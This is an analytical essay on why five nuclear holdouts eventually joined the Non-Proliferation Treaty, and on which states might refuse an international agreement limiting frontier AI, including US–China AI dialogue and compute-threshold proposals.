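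Brazil does not need to settle the matter soon. In July 2026 the Russian defence news agency ЦАМТО reported in *Бразилия откладывает спуск на воду первой АПЛ, как минимум, до 2038 года* (2026) that Brazil's defence ministry had told Congress that a lack of money had delayed the submarine's delivery from 2034 to at least 2038. But the IAEA will need an agreed procedure before nuclear fuel goes into the submarine, and perhaps earlier if Brazil wants to exempt the prototype's fuel from ordinary inspection.

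## Whether security, regime change or prestige explains the accessions

No single explanation fits all five accessions. The end of a military threat made it possible for South Africa to join, a new ruling coalition led Argentina to join, and concern for prestige best explains when France, China and Brazil joined. These explanations cover only the decision to join the treaty, and Brazil's earlier and larger concession, opening its plants to inspectors, would need a different one.

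### The three arguments

The three explanations share one form:

1. A state stays out for a particular reason.
2. That reason loses its force.
3. So the state joins.

According to the security argument, states refused the treaty because they feared for their safety. According to the regime argument, refusing served their rulers' interests, and according to the prestige argument, it earned them respect. France and China could keep their weapons if they joined, so the security argument works for them only if they joined because they had grown more worried about new nuclear powers. The prestige argument also covers leaders who came to want something that other governments give only to states in good standing.

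Each argument's conclusion follows only if the first premise gives the state's only reason for staying out, since a state with another reason would still not join. Brazil, for example, had secret plants to protect even though it had no serious enemy to deter.

The three arguments resemble three models that the political scientist Scott Sagan proposed in the 1990s to explain why states build nuclear weapons: security, domestic politics and norms. *Why Do States Build*, a paper from the US Air Force's university, treats these models as pressures that act on a state together, not as rival explanations. That is a sensible way to read the accessions too, although building a bomb and refusing a treaty are different choices. France built bombs and then joined the treaty, while Argentina refused to join for decades without building any.

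### The five cases compared

The cells in the table record, in order, whether the predicted change happened, whether it came before the decision to join, and whether documents or interviews show that it mattered to the people deciding.

| State and decision | Security | Regime | Prestige |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, late 1989 | Yes; nine months before; yes, though de Klerk's own account came later | Expected, not complete; at the same time; yes for some officials, unclear for de Klerk | Yes, a chance to end old isolation; at the same time; yes |
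| Argentina, 1989 | Yes, but the threat had been mild; years before; no | Yes, in 1983 and 1989; six years and a few months before; yes for 1989 | Partly; before; yes, but mainly for Washington's approval |
| France, June 1991 | Partly; the Gulf War before, most discoveries in Iraq after; some | No | Yes; before; yes |
| China, August 1991 | Slightly; before; only among experts | No | Yes; before; yes, mostly from anonymous interviews |
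| Brazil, spring 1997 | Yes, but the threat had been mild; more than a decade before; no | Yes, in 1985; twelve years before; no | Yes; about two years before; yes |

Prestige fits the cases in the table best, but it is also the easiest of the three explanations to support, since most governments want something from other governments at any given time. Regime change does not explain why France and China joined, because both did so under the same rulers as before.

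### How far a receding threat explains joining

Of the five, only South Africa saw a serious military threat recede shortly before it decided to join. Argentina and Brazil never had much to fear from each other. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) quotes Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats."

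Some scholars disagree and think Argentina and Brazil faced a security dilemma, in which each developed nuclear technology as insurance against the other and so gave the other more reason to do the same. Others accept that the two armies distrusted each other, and even planned for war, but think resentment of foreign nuclear restrictions was stronger than this fear. Spektor (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, compared the two views using newly declassified documents and interviews.

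His findings mostly support the second view. Brazil's army, navy and air force each ran their own secret nuclear laboratories because they were competing for money, not as part of a grand plan. The navy won while arguing for submarine reactors and against a bomb. Argentina kept cooperating with Brazil even though it knew about the Brazilian air force's test site in the Amazon, which Brazil was still denying existed. A government that felt seriously threatened would be unlikely to do that.

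Spektor concludes that neither Brazil nor Argentina feared the other's nuclear programme enough to have a strong incentive for rivalry. The secret Brazilian study that warned Argentina might make a nuclear device first is some evidence against this conclusion. But the warning did not lead to a race, and the generals in both countries had already chosen to cooperate.

If the threat was mild, its end cannot explain much about why Argentina and Brazil joined. The lack of a serious threat still mattered, because it let them renounce nuclear explosives without giving up protection they needed.

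### How far new rulers explain joining

South Africa is the closest thing to a test of the regime explanation. On 3 September 1985, Botha and his senior ministers met to reconsider the bomb programme. Foreign banks were calling in their loans and capital was leaving the country. According to *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, the ministers kept the target of seven bombs, approved 36 million rand for facilities, and were at no point willing to consider signing the treaty. Four years later, under similar economic pressure, de Klerk decided to give up the bombs and join the treaty.

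The comparison favours the regime explanation only up to a point. South African troops were still fighting in Angola in 1985, but their war there was over by late 1989, so the country's security had improved too. De Klerk also came from the same party as Botha, so the regime had not yet changed, although its leader's plan for the country had.

The same chapter offers another reading of the contrast. It rates foreign threats as credible and severe in both 1985 and 1989–93, while its rating of South Africa's confidence that concessions would bring relief rises from low to high. However, it attributes disarmament mainly to the approaching end of apartheid.

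For Argentina, the best version of the regime explanation concerns economic policy. In a 1994 article, *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint*, the political scientist Etel Solingen argued that coalitions which open their economies are more likely to accept nuclear limits, because they depend on foreign investors and lenders and a secret nuclear programme would scare them off. Coalitions built on protected industries and the armed forces have less to lose from isolation. Solingen compared regions and governments but did not estimate a statistical effect.

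Spektor's research supports her account of the mechanism. He found that finance ministries and some businesses in both countries had come to see the nuclear programmes as an obstacle to growth because they discouraged foreign investment. The elected presidents of the mid-1980s were short of money and unable or unwilling to close the programmes, so they tried to make them less alarming to other countries.

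Solingen's argument fits Argentina's and Brazil's acceptance of inspection better than it fits Brazil's refusal to join the treaty, which continued under Collor. It also doesn't explain China's accession, since China had no change of regime and had been opening its economy for more than a decade before it joined.

Democracy has even less support as a general cause. Way and Weeks (2012) describe a surprising consensus in earlier statistical work that domestic political institutions have little effect on which states seek nuclear weapons. They challenge that consensus by separating different kinds of dictatorship, so the question is still open. These studies are also about seeking weapons, and a democracy that doesn't want a bomb may still refuse a treaty it thinks unfair, as Argentina did for 11 years.

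Sara Kutchesfahani, writing in Nuclear Engineering International in 2012, gives more credit to experts than to presidents. Argentine and Brazilian scientists and diplomats sat on a joint committee that met every 120 days, alternating between the two countries. They exchanged technical information and designed the mutual inspection system that the presidents adopted. She traces this community of experts to the late 1960s, when its members first worked together against the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

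Her account explains well how Argentina and Brazil got a workable inspection plan. It cannot explain who joined the treaty and when, because the same experts advised Menem, who wanted to join, and Collor, who did not.

### How far prestige explains joining

Unlike security or regime change, prestige can explain why Mitterrand and the Chinese leadership changed their minds in 1991 after refusing the treaty for years, and why Brazil joined when it had nothing practical left to gain or lose. In all three cases, the evidence includes either something written before the decision or records of what officials said in private.

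*Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, a statistical study by Fuhrmann and Li of when states ratified similar treaties, those creating regional nuclear-weapon-free zones, found only limited support for the idea that states join to improve their reputation. The study covered all 109 states eligible to join a zone and used event history analysis, which estimates how various factors change the chance that a state still outside a treaty will join in a given year. States with recent military conflicts or nuclear resources were less likely to ratify. States that expected conflict with a nuclear power were more likely to, presumably because those powers promise not to attack zone members with nuclear weapons.

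Regional zones attract less attention than the global treaty, so joining one does less for a state's reputation. The result is still evidence against prestige as a general explanation. Prestige may matter mainly to states that claim a special place in the world, such as France and China, which had permanent seats on the Security Council, and Brazil, which wanted one.

Jacques Hymans, another political scientist, offers a different account of national pride in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), which compares leaders in France, Australia, Argentina and India. He argues that leaders who decide to build a bomb combine intense fear of an enemy with great pride in their nation. Argentine leaders had the pride without the fear, so they resisted the treaty but did not seek a weapon. This account fits Argentina's refusal well but is less useful for explaining its accession, since leaders'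 ideas of their nation change slowly and Argentina's policy changed within months of Menem taking office.

### India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out

All five states joined, so a cause they shared may also have been present in states that did not. India, Pakistan and Israel also saw the Cold War end and the treaty's membership grow, without joining. Under the treaty's cut-off rule, they could join only by disarming, as South Africa had done.

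The regime explanation fits India, Israel and Pakistan poorly. India and Israel had elected governments for most of the period, and Pakistan had them for most of the 1990s. India began to open its economy in 1991, at about the same time as Argentina and Brazil. Yet India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan, also under an elected government, did the same later that month. According to Scheinman (2021), the tests ended any realistic prospect of reversing the two programmes.

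Embarrassment was not enough to bring the three into the treaty either. Very few states remained outside it by the end of 1998, so the three had good reason to feel conspicuous, but they still did not join. The embarrassment of being among the last outsiders may have worked on China partly because China had to give up so little to join.

Security explains the accessions better, because the end of the Cold War brought peace to South Africa's borders but did not settle India's disputes with Pakistan and China or Israel's with its neighbours. *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties* (2024), a statistical study covering 1976 to 2020, found that states in rivalries took longer to ratify disarmament treaties. It found only weak evidence that alliances speed up ratification.

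That study also found that states were slower to join treaties with strong obligations, but faster when the terms were precise and when the treaty gave tasks to an outside body. The last finding fits Argentina and Brazil poorly, because the outside body was what they most disliked. An average across many countries and treaties can easily hide such exceptions, particularly among states with secret plants.

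Comparing South Africa with India, Pakistan and Israel does not isolate the effect of security threats either, because the countries also differed in other ways. None of the other three was about to hand power to a party its rulers had banned, and none faced sanctions as broad as those over apartheid. Since South Africa is the only one of the four that disarmed, the comparison cannot show which of these differences explains its decision.

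Staying outside the treaty became easier for India in 2008, when the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from its rules even though India did not accept full-scope safeguards. Some members had objected, according to The Loop's *Rebuilding nuclear credibility through fair energy access*. India applied to join the group in 2016, and the United States reaffirmed its support in 2023. Other states outside the treaty could reasonably conclude that a sufficiently important state might obtain nuclear trade without joining the treaty.

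### Holdouts that gave way to suppliers in the 1970s

Italy, Japan and South Korea had signed the treaty but delayed ratifying it. They ratified within about two years of India's 1974 test. These cases are useful because the Cold War was far from over and none of the three had a change of regime that would explain the decision.

*The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney 2020) traces the change to their suppliers. In 1969 President Richard Nixon had ordered "no arm twisting" of other states over the treaty. His adviser Henry Kissinger had secretly told Japan that Washington did not want it to ratify, so that China would remain unsure of Japan's nuclear intentions. Five days after the Indian test, Kissinger ordered a review of this policy. American officials then led Italy and Japan to believe that their supplies of nuclear fuel and technology depended on ratification, and repeatedly assured Japan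 that the earlier advice no longer applied.

Canada was more explicit, making uranium for Italy and reactors for South Korea conditional on ratification. O'Mahoney argues that South Korea ratified because of the Canadian threat, whereas many scholars had credited American pressure. He suggests that the United States found such threats harder to make because it had so many other dealings with its allies.

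Opponents of the treaty in Italy and Japan cited India's test as proof that non-proliferation was failing and that their countries should keep the option of a bomb. On security grounds alone, the test was a reason to delay joining, but supplier pressure outweighed it.

A 2009 study by Matthew Fuhrmann, which O'Mahoney summarises, found that treaty members were on average no more likely than other states to receive civilian nuclear technology, and in some respects less likely. O'Mahoney's documents show that suppliers sometimes threatened to cut off particular states and that these threats worked, which is consistent with Fuhrmann's average.

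Canada and the United States put similar pressure on Argentina and Brazil, but without the same result. Italy, Japan and South Korea had already signed, relied heavily on imported fuel or reactors, and had American protection. Argentina and Brazil had not signed, and they responded by building enrichment plants. In Spektor's account, the restrictions also led them to cooperate. By the late 1970s both were trying either to join the suppliers' group or to weaken it, and they had to share information to do so.

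In August 1974 Fred Iklé, who headed the American arms control agency, concentrated pressure on Japan and Italy because, he told Kissinger, they were "close to a decision". That choice of targets may explain why the pressure worked.

### North Korea and whether membership restrains

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 and gave notice on 12 March 1993 that it would leave. It suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had served almost all of the required three months' notice in 1993. According to the Arms Control Association, there is still no definitive legal opinion on whether it remains a member.

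*North Korea's Withdrawal from the NPT*, an essay published by E-International Relations, considers whether the country left because the balance of power around it changed or because its leaders came to need the support of a different group. The essay favours the first explanation. If that is right, security can help explain both accession and withdrawal, since a state can more safely join when it feels less threatened and may leave when it feels more threatened.

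North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 despite having a powerful enemy, so a state can join without being ready to comply with it. Its accession would have looked like a success at the time. For the same reason, the later accessions do not by themselves show that membership restrained any of the five states.

CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* gives two main reasons to think that it can, both taken from work by Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu. Inspections give other governments information about what a member is doing, which makes cheating riskier. Membership can also strengthen domestic opponents of a bomb. Iklé made a similar argument in 1974, when he told Kissinger that ratifying would make a decision to build one harder at home.

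The CSIS article adds that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. This is a fair point in the treaty's favour, but it depends on treating North Korea as having left.

Measuring the treaty's effect is difficult because states choose whether to join. A government with no interest in a bomb is more likely to join and also less likely to build one, so members would look restrained even if the treaty had no effect. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* examines whether statistics can ever separate the treaty's effect from that of states' choice to join. Six of the 13 quantitative studies it counts found that membership was associated with less proliferation.

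Fuhrmann and Lupu's 2016 study tried to account for how willing each state already was to accept such commitments, and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The correction is only as reliable as the estimate of willingness, which nobody can observe directly. Even so, the result is better evidence that the treaty restrains its members than a simple comparison of members with outsiders.

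### What general studies can say about late joiners

In 2011 Sagan wrote, "We know very little about why different governments joined the NPT." Much of the statistical literature is about who seeks nuclear weapons, and little of it is about who joins treaties.

According to O'Mahoney, *Leaders and laggards* (Way and Sasikumar 2004) tested a wide range of economic, security and political motives for ratifying the treaty, including two combinations. The first was a dangerous neighbourhood together with a defence pact, since a threatened state with a strong ally may not need its own bomb. The second was advanced industry together with high energy needs, since a country that could build a bomb may still want foreign nuclear supplies more than a bomb.

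These combinations help test explanations that rely on one cause. South Africa was in a dangerous region, had no security pact, and built bombs. South Korea was also in a dangerous region but had a pact, and it gave way under pressure from a supplier.

Results for the typical state may nevertheless tell us little about the five. Suppose that an ordinary state outside the treaty had a 10 per cent chance of joining each year. The chance that it would still be outside after 23 years is

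0.9²³ ≈ 0.09.

If each state outside the treaty had a 10 per cent chance of joining in any year, only about one in eleven would wait as long as South Africa did. The 10 per cent is an assumption for illustration, but any similar figure leads to the same conclusion. States that refuse for decades are few and unusual, and averages mostly reflect the many that join easily.

Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, groups the research by five explanations: national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits that depend on joining, and domestic politics. He stresses that several causes can act at once and concludes that scholars still need to test the theories against one another. His list shows a real gap in the three explanations used here, which do not properly account for pressure from suppliers. That pressure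 did little to bring the five states into the treaty, but it was decisive for South Korea.

### Which conditions look necessary

Five cases cannot prove that a condition was necessary for joining, but a single state that joined without it rules it out. A change of regime was not necessary, because France and China joined without one. Neither was the suppliers' 1992 rule, because France, China and South Africa had joined or decided to join before the suppliers adopted it. The end of the Cold War came before or during all five decisions, so these cases cannot rule it out, but the ratifications of the 1970s show that a state could abandon its resistance without it.

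Leaders in none of the five states thought that joining the treaty would deprive them of protection they needed, whereas leaders in India, Pakistan and Israel apparently did. France and China could keep their arsenals. Argentina and Brazil had no enemy that required a bomb, and South Africa no longer faced the enemy it had built its bombs against.

This argument risks being circular, because any state that joins has shown that it thought it could accept the consequences. The evidence therefore has to come from before the decision. It consists of a 1988 paper in which South Africa's foreign ministry asked what the bombs could be aimed at, the Brazilian admiral's remark, and, for France and China, the text of the treaty.

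Meeting this condition was not enough to bring a state into the treaty. France and China had met it since 1968, and Brazil probably had for most of its years outside. Each of the five also had a new use for membership shortly before it decided. Mitterrand wanted influence over non-proliferation policy, China's leaders wanted to recover from Tiananmen, de Klerk wanted an end to isolation, Menem wanted American friendship, and Cardoso wanted Brazil to be fully accepted abroad. These aims are so varied that it would be hard to predict accession by looking for a new use for membership. They are still a reason to consider what a government wants at the moment, as well as its old objections to the treaty.

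Other conditions helped in some countries. New leaders were decisive in South Africa and Argentina. China and Brazil each found it more awkward to refuse after a peer joined. Mutual inspection made the treaty easier for Brazil to accept, but it probably delayed Argentina's accession.

### Five cases that were not independent

The five decisions provide less evidence than five independent cases would. France's announcement affected China, and Argentina and Brazil coordinated their policies for decades. There are perhaps three independent cases, and only South Africa's involves a state that gave up nuclear weapons.

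Several causes also coincided. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed gave Mitterrand an occasion for his plan and hurried Argentina and Brazil towards an agreement with the IAEA. But in South Africa, according to *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, officials feared that the public would see "another Iraq", and this was one reason they hid the country's past weapons. A cause that all five states shared could affect them differently, so its timing alone is weak evidence that it led them to join.

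Hindsight makes the accessions look more predictable than they were. On 20 January 1989 the CIA completed an estimate of South Africa's future in the 1990s, which concluded that the government had withstood more than four years of unprecedented pressure and that no changes were imminent. Eight months later, de Klerk told his officials that he would end apartheid and dismantle the bombs. The analysts knew about the sanctions and the settlement in Angola, both of which later accounts treat as major causes. But they could not know that Botha, who had suffered a stroke on 18 January, would soon leave office.

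### Whether France and China belong with the others

A useful explanation of why the five states joined has to identify which advantage or disadvantage of membership changed. Saying that each joined once the advantages came to outweigh the disadvantages explains very little, because the same could be said of any decision by any government. Which change mattered depended on whether a state had something to give up.

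Joining required almost no sacrifice at home from France or China at any point, so only the value of membership needs explaining, and prestige is a natural explanation. South Africa had to decide whether it could give up its bombs before prestige could matter. An account based on France and China would miss that decision and make accession look easier than it was for South Africa.

Brazil accepted inspection between 1990 and 1994 and joined the treaty in 1998. It belongs with France and China if its accession is the event to explain. Its earlier acceptance of inspection is a better guide to how a state comes to accept real limits, and it places Brazil with Argentina, where civilian control and economic policy mattered much more than prestige. By that measure, only South Africa, Argentina and Brazil made real concessions, and in all three the leaders who made them had recently taken over from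 others who would not.

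## Which states could refuse an AI agreement, and on what grounds

No binding treaty limiting frontier AI appears to be in force in December 2026, so no state has yet refused one. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not limit how capable a model may be. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the developers of the most capable models, but it is EU law, not a treaty that other states could join. Researchers have written the most detailed plan for a limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) provides the full draft text of an agreement led by the United States and China, but acknowledges that the political will for it does not exist.

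Any list of AI holdouts is, for now, a forecast of which states would probably refuse. In 1968 France was responding to the text of a treaty, whereas governments today are mostly reacting to the idea of AI rules or to non-binding statements. Some may change their minds when they see actual terms.

### What makes a state an AI holdout

An AI holdout is a state that meets two conditions:

1. It can develop AI at or near the frontier, or it controls chips or data centres that others need to do so.
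2. It refuses to join an agreement limiting frontier AI, or would probably refuse if one were on offer.

The definition should include chips and data centres because a place can matter to an agreement without having a leading AI company. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. An agreement that controlled chips would have to cover its factories, but Beijing would be very unlikely to accept Taiwan's government as a party.

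How much capability counts depends on the limit. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Suppose that one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A thousand of them would then reach the limit in

10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days.

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a thousand would cost roughly $31 million. Dozens of states could afford that and break the limit, but few could threaten the leaders, because frontier development also takes skilled staff, good data and many failed experiments. But the gap between the two groups is narrower than it may seem. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was close to the frontier in early 2025, took only about four times as much computing as the draft would allow.

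A state can also become important to an AI agreement quickly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites about four months as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, and 12 months as the fastest planned construction of one that draws a gigawatt of power. Argentina and Brazil needed years to build their enrichment plants. The states that matter two years after an AI agreement opens for signature may therefore differ from those that were worth persuading when it opened.

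Finke also explains why a single holdout could undo an agreement. The law of treaties lets members withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances that they did not foresee. He thinks a likely example is a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than its members have.

### How far apart the leading states are

The available estimates measure different things, and only two of them come from comparing the performance of actual models.

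| Gap | Size | Date of estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| American models over Chinese models | About 7 months | 2026 | How long Chinese models take, on average, to match American benchmark scores |
| The United States over China, if it paused alone | About 6 months | 2025 | A judgement of when the nearest Chinese company would catch up |
| The United States and China over everyone else, if both stopped | A couple of years | 2025 | A judgement of when the next developer would catch up |
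| The best models over open-weight models | About 3 months | October 2025 | How long open-weight models take, on average, to match the best scores |
| American chips over Chinese chips | "Many years" | November 2026 | The opinion of the US treasury secretary |

Finke takes the seven-month figure from Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. That figure covers only released models, so it would miss a lead that a company kept to itself. The second and third figures are from Scher and colleagues, who use them to argue that a halt must extend to every country.

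Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. The three-month figure also comes from Epoch AI and is more than a year old. It is smaller than the gap between the United States and China partly because American companies published some of the leading open-weight models themselves. These models let a holdout state with no AI company of its own start close to the frontier. Pakistan reportedly received a bomb design from China but still had to enrich the uranium. A state that downloads an open-weight model has the finished product, although it would still need many chips to train a better one.

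TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave his view of Chinese chips while explaining why Chinese companies had ordered so few of the Nvidia processors that Washington lets them buy. He was defending US export controls, so he had a reason to exaggerate how far behind China is. But if China is even a few years behind in chips and only months behind in models, its companies are doing well with worse equipment.

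### The United States

The United States has the strongest record of refusal. In February 2025 it declined to sign the Paris AI summit's statement, which about 60 countries supported, including China, France and India. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. That September, President Donald Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary and contains no commitments to other governments.

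Trump restated the position on 19 November 2026 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, China. He told the other leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation," but added that the technology had "some bad elements" (News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026)). The reason he has repeatedly given is that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China (Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026)).

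The next day Trump told reporters in Washington that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out that he did not explain what the guardrails would cover or when the two governments would negotiate them.

The two statements are compatible if "globalist" means rules made by the United Nations or some other large body. The United States might then refuse a universal agreement but accept a bargain with its main rival. Or Trump may simply have been addressing different audiences. In September, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) had already described officials discussing limits in private while Trump dismissed them in public. Private conduct is usually better evidence than speeches, but these talks had committed neither side to much.

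### China

China supports international AI governance in general. It signed the Paris statement, published its own Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. On 28 September 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for the United Nations to remain the "main channel" and for a "fair and equitable" system, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese state news agency's account that Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control".

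None of these positions commits China to limiting its own most capable models. China also risks little by supporting a UN system as long as the United States opposes one, and its support appeals to the many countries it is trying to win over with open-source AI. China's calls for fairness may be sincere, as its early attacks on the NPT may have been, but they do not show whether it would sign a treaty that stopped its companies from catching up.

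### What became of the US–China dialogue

The dialogue grew out of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, after which China confirmed that the two countries would hold formal talks on AI governance (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). In July, MacCarthy and Schonander advised both sides to limit the talks to a modest exchange of technical practices and to exclude export controls and open-source policy (*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). They warned that an earlier meeting, in Geneva in 2024, had stalled.

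The talks began as part of trade negotiations led by Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. The two men set up the dialogue and held its first session during consultations in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The White House announced the result on 25 September and Beijing confirmed it the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical. The two governments would "exchange views on risks and benefits", meet again in November, and create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American text follows Trump in calling AI "super intelligence", while the Chinese text does not.

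Neither text defined an incident. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to deal with serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents.

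Before the November meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. The outcome in Shenzhen was an understanding between the presidents that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Bessent described it in a television interview, but it appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has publicly explained which military actions the understanding covers or how anyone would monitor it. It is also unclear whether the promised second session took place separately from the presidents' meeting.

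By late November, the dialogue had produced a plan for a hotline, an unwritten understanding and a promise of guardrails. Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought relations between the two countries might not allow much more than the September results.

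### Britain, France, India and the Gulf states

Britain also declined to sign the Paris statement, but for a different reason from the United States. Its government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Britain objected to a vague statement, not to limits as such, so its refusal is poor evidence that it would reject a treaty. It had hosted the first of these summits, at Bletchley Park in 2023, where the United States and China signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI.

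France hosted the Paris summit and is subject to the EU's AI Act. How it negotiated that law reveals more about its position than its signature in Paris does. In November 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for the most general models, largely to protect young European companies such as the French developer Mistral. It accepted a compromise a few months later. France could well support an AI agreement in principle but resist any clause that hurt Mistral.

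India, which co-chaired the Paris summit, is the only country in this group that still refuses to join the NPT because the treaty has two classes of member. It would probably check any AI agreement for the same fault.

On 15 November 2026 India and Britain joined the United States, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and five other countries in signing a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains (Asianet Newsable, *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*). The declaration does not limit anyone's AI development, but it ties the signatories more closely to American technology.

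The Gulf states depend most on that technology. The Emirates are building some of the world's largest data centres, mainly with American chips and partners, and Washington can interrupt the supply. On 16 November it tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad (CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*). Four days later Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States. If he carries this out, the Gulf states would have much less to contribute to an agreement or withhold from it. They would probably follow Washington's lead on joining, unless China offered them enough chips to choose otherwise.

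### Loss, entrenchment and discrimination again

The objections to the NPT concerned loss, entrenchment and discrimination, and all three could apply to an AI agreement.

The United States objects mainly to what it would lose. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft would give up the American lead, risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. A limit on computing might also hurt American companies more than Chinese ones, since the Americans have more and better chips that would sit idle. But this does not fully explain the refusal in Paris, because that statement was not binding and the United States would have lost almost nothing by signing it. Like France in 1968, the Trump administration may be refusing on principle, because it objects to international authority over AI as such. Or it may have seen the statement as a first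 step towards costly rules.

China could object that an agreement to stop development today would entrench the United States' lead. A commentator named Chen, quoted by Asia Times, accuses Washington of promoting global AI rules that would lock other nations into permanent disadvantage. This is not an official Chinese position, but it closely resembles what Brazil's Araujo Castro called the freezing of world power. China would also have little reason to accept a halt because, as McGuire observed, it is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

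The most likely complaint from other states is discrimination. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets the same training limit for all members, which makes it look fairer than the NPT. But it bans only new training above the limit and aims to preserve access to current AI that is safe. States that had already trained large models could presumably keep using many of them, much as states that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their arsenals. The draft's executive council would also begin with two members, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can respond faster and reflects who holds power. The French and Indian governments could complain of "dual control" by the United States and China, as French diplomats once did of the United States and the Soviet Union.

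### When the leading power is the one that refuses

The NPT's sponsors were the two leading powers, and the holdouts were all weaker. An AI agreement could reverse this, because the leader is the state most likely to refuse it. A limit on frontier AI restricts whoever is at the frontier, so the United States would give up more than the states behind it. The United States also has the strongest influence over the supply of advanced chips. Pressure from suppliers worked on South Korea, Italy and Japan in the 1970s, but no group of states has comparable leverage over the United States in AI.

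The American lead in AI does make some cooperation easier. Chan thinks that Trump's confidence in that lead gives him more room to approve talks with China. But the United States gives up very little by talking, while accepting a limit would mean giving up its lead. In 1968 the superpowers wanted a treaty partly because they feared that many more states might soon have the bomb. The United States may likewise come to want an AI agreement if its lead shrinks, or if it decides that AI threatens it no matter who is ahead.

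## What might bring an AI holdout into an agreement

Six conditions helped to bring nuclear holdouts into the NPT or into full inspection, and each has a rough counterpart in AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such work make the well-known objections that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies build it, and that it is hard to detect. Hatz replies that learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself. Setting out each condition as an argument therefore helps to show which premise fails for AI.

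### A receding threat

South Africa could give up its bombs once the Cuban troops it feared were leaving Angola. The AI version of the argument is:

1. A government refuses to limit AI because it fears that a rival would get ahead.
2. That fear fades, or the government comes to fear AI itself more than it fears the rival.
3. So the limit no longer looks like a sacrifice of security, and the government can accept it.

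The United States and China are still rivals. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the US treasury secretary thinks American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

Fear of AI itself has grown, at least among the people who build it. On 30 November 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). Paul Christiano, head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026, gave lectures that month. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), a summary of the lectures, reports his estimate that the chance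 of an AI takeover is roughly 50% if companies build AI as fast as they can.

But a government that fears AI may conclude that it should build the technology before others do. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wants to slow development but rejects a pause. He wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

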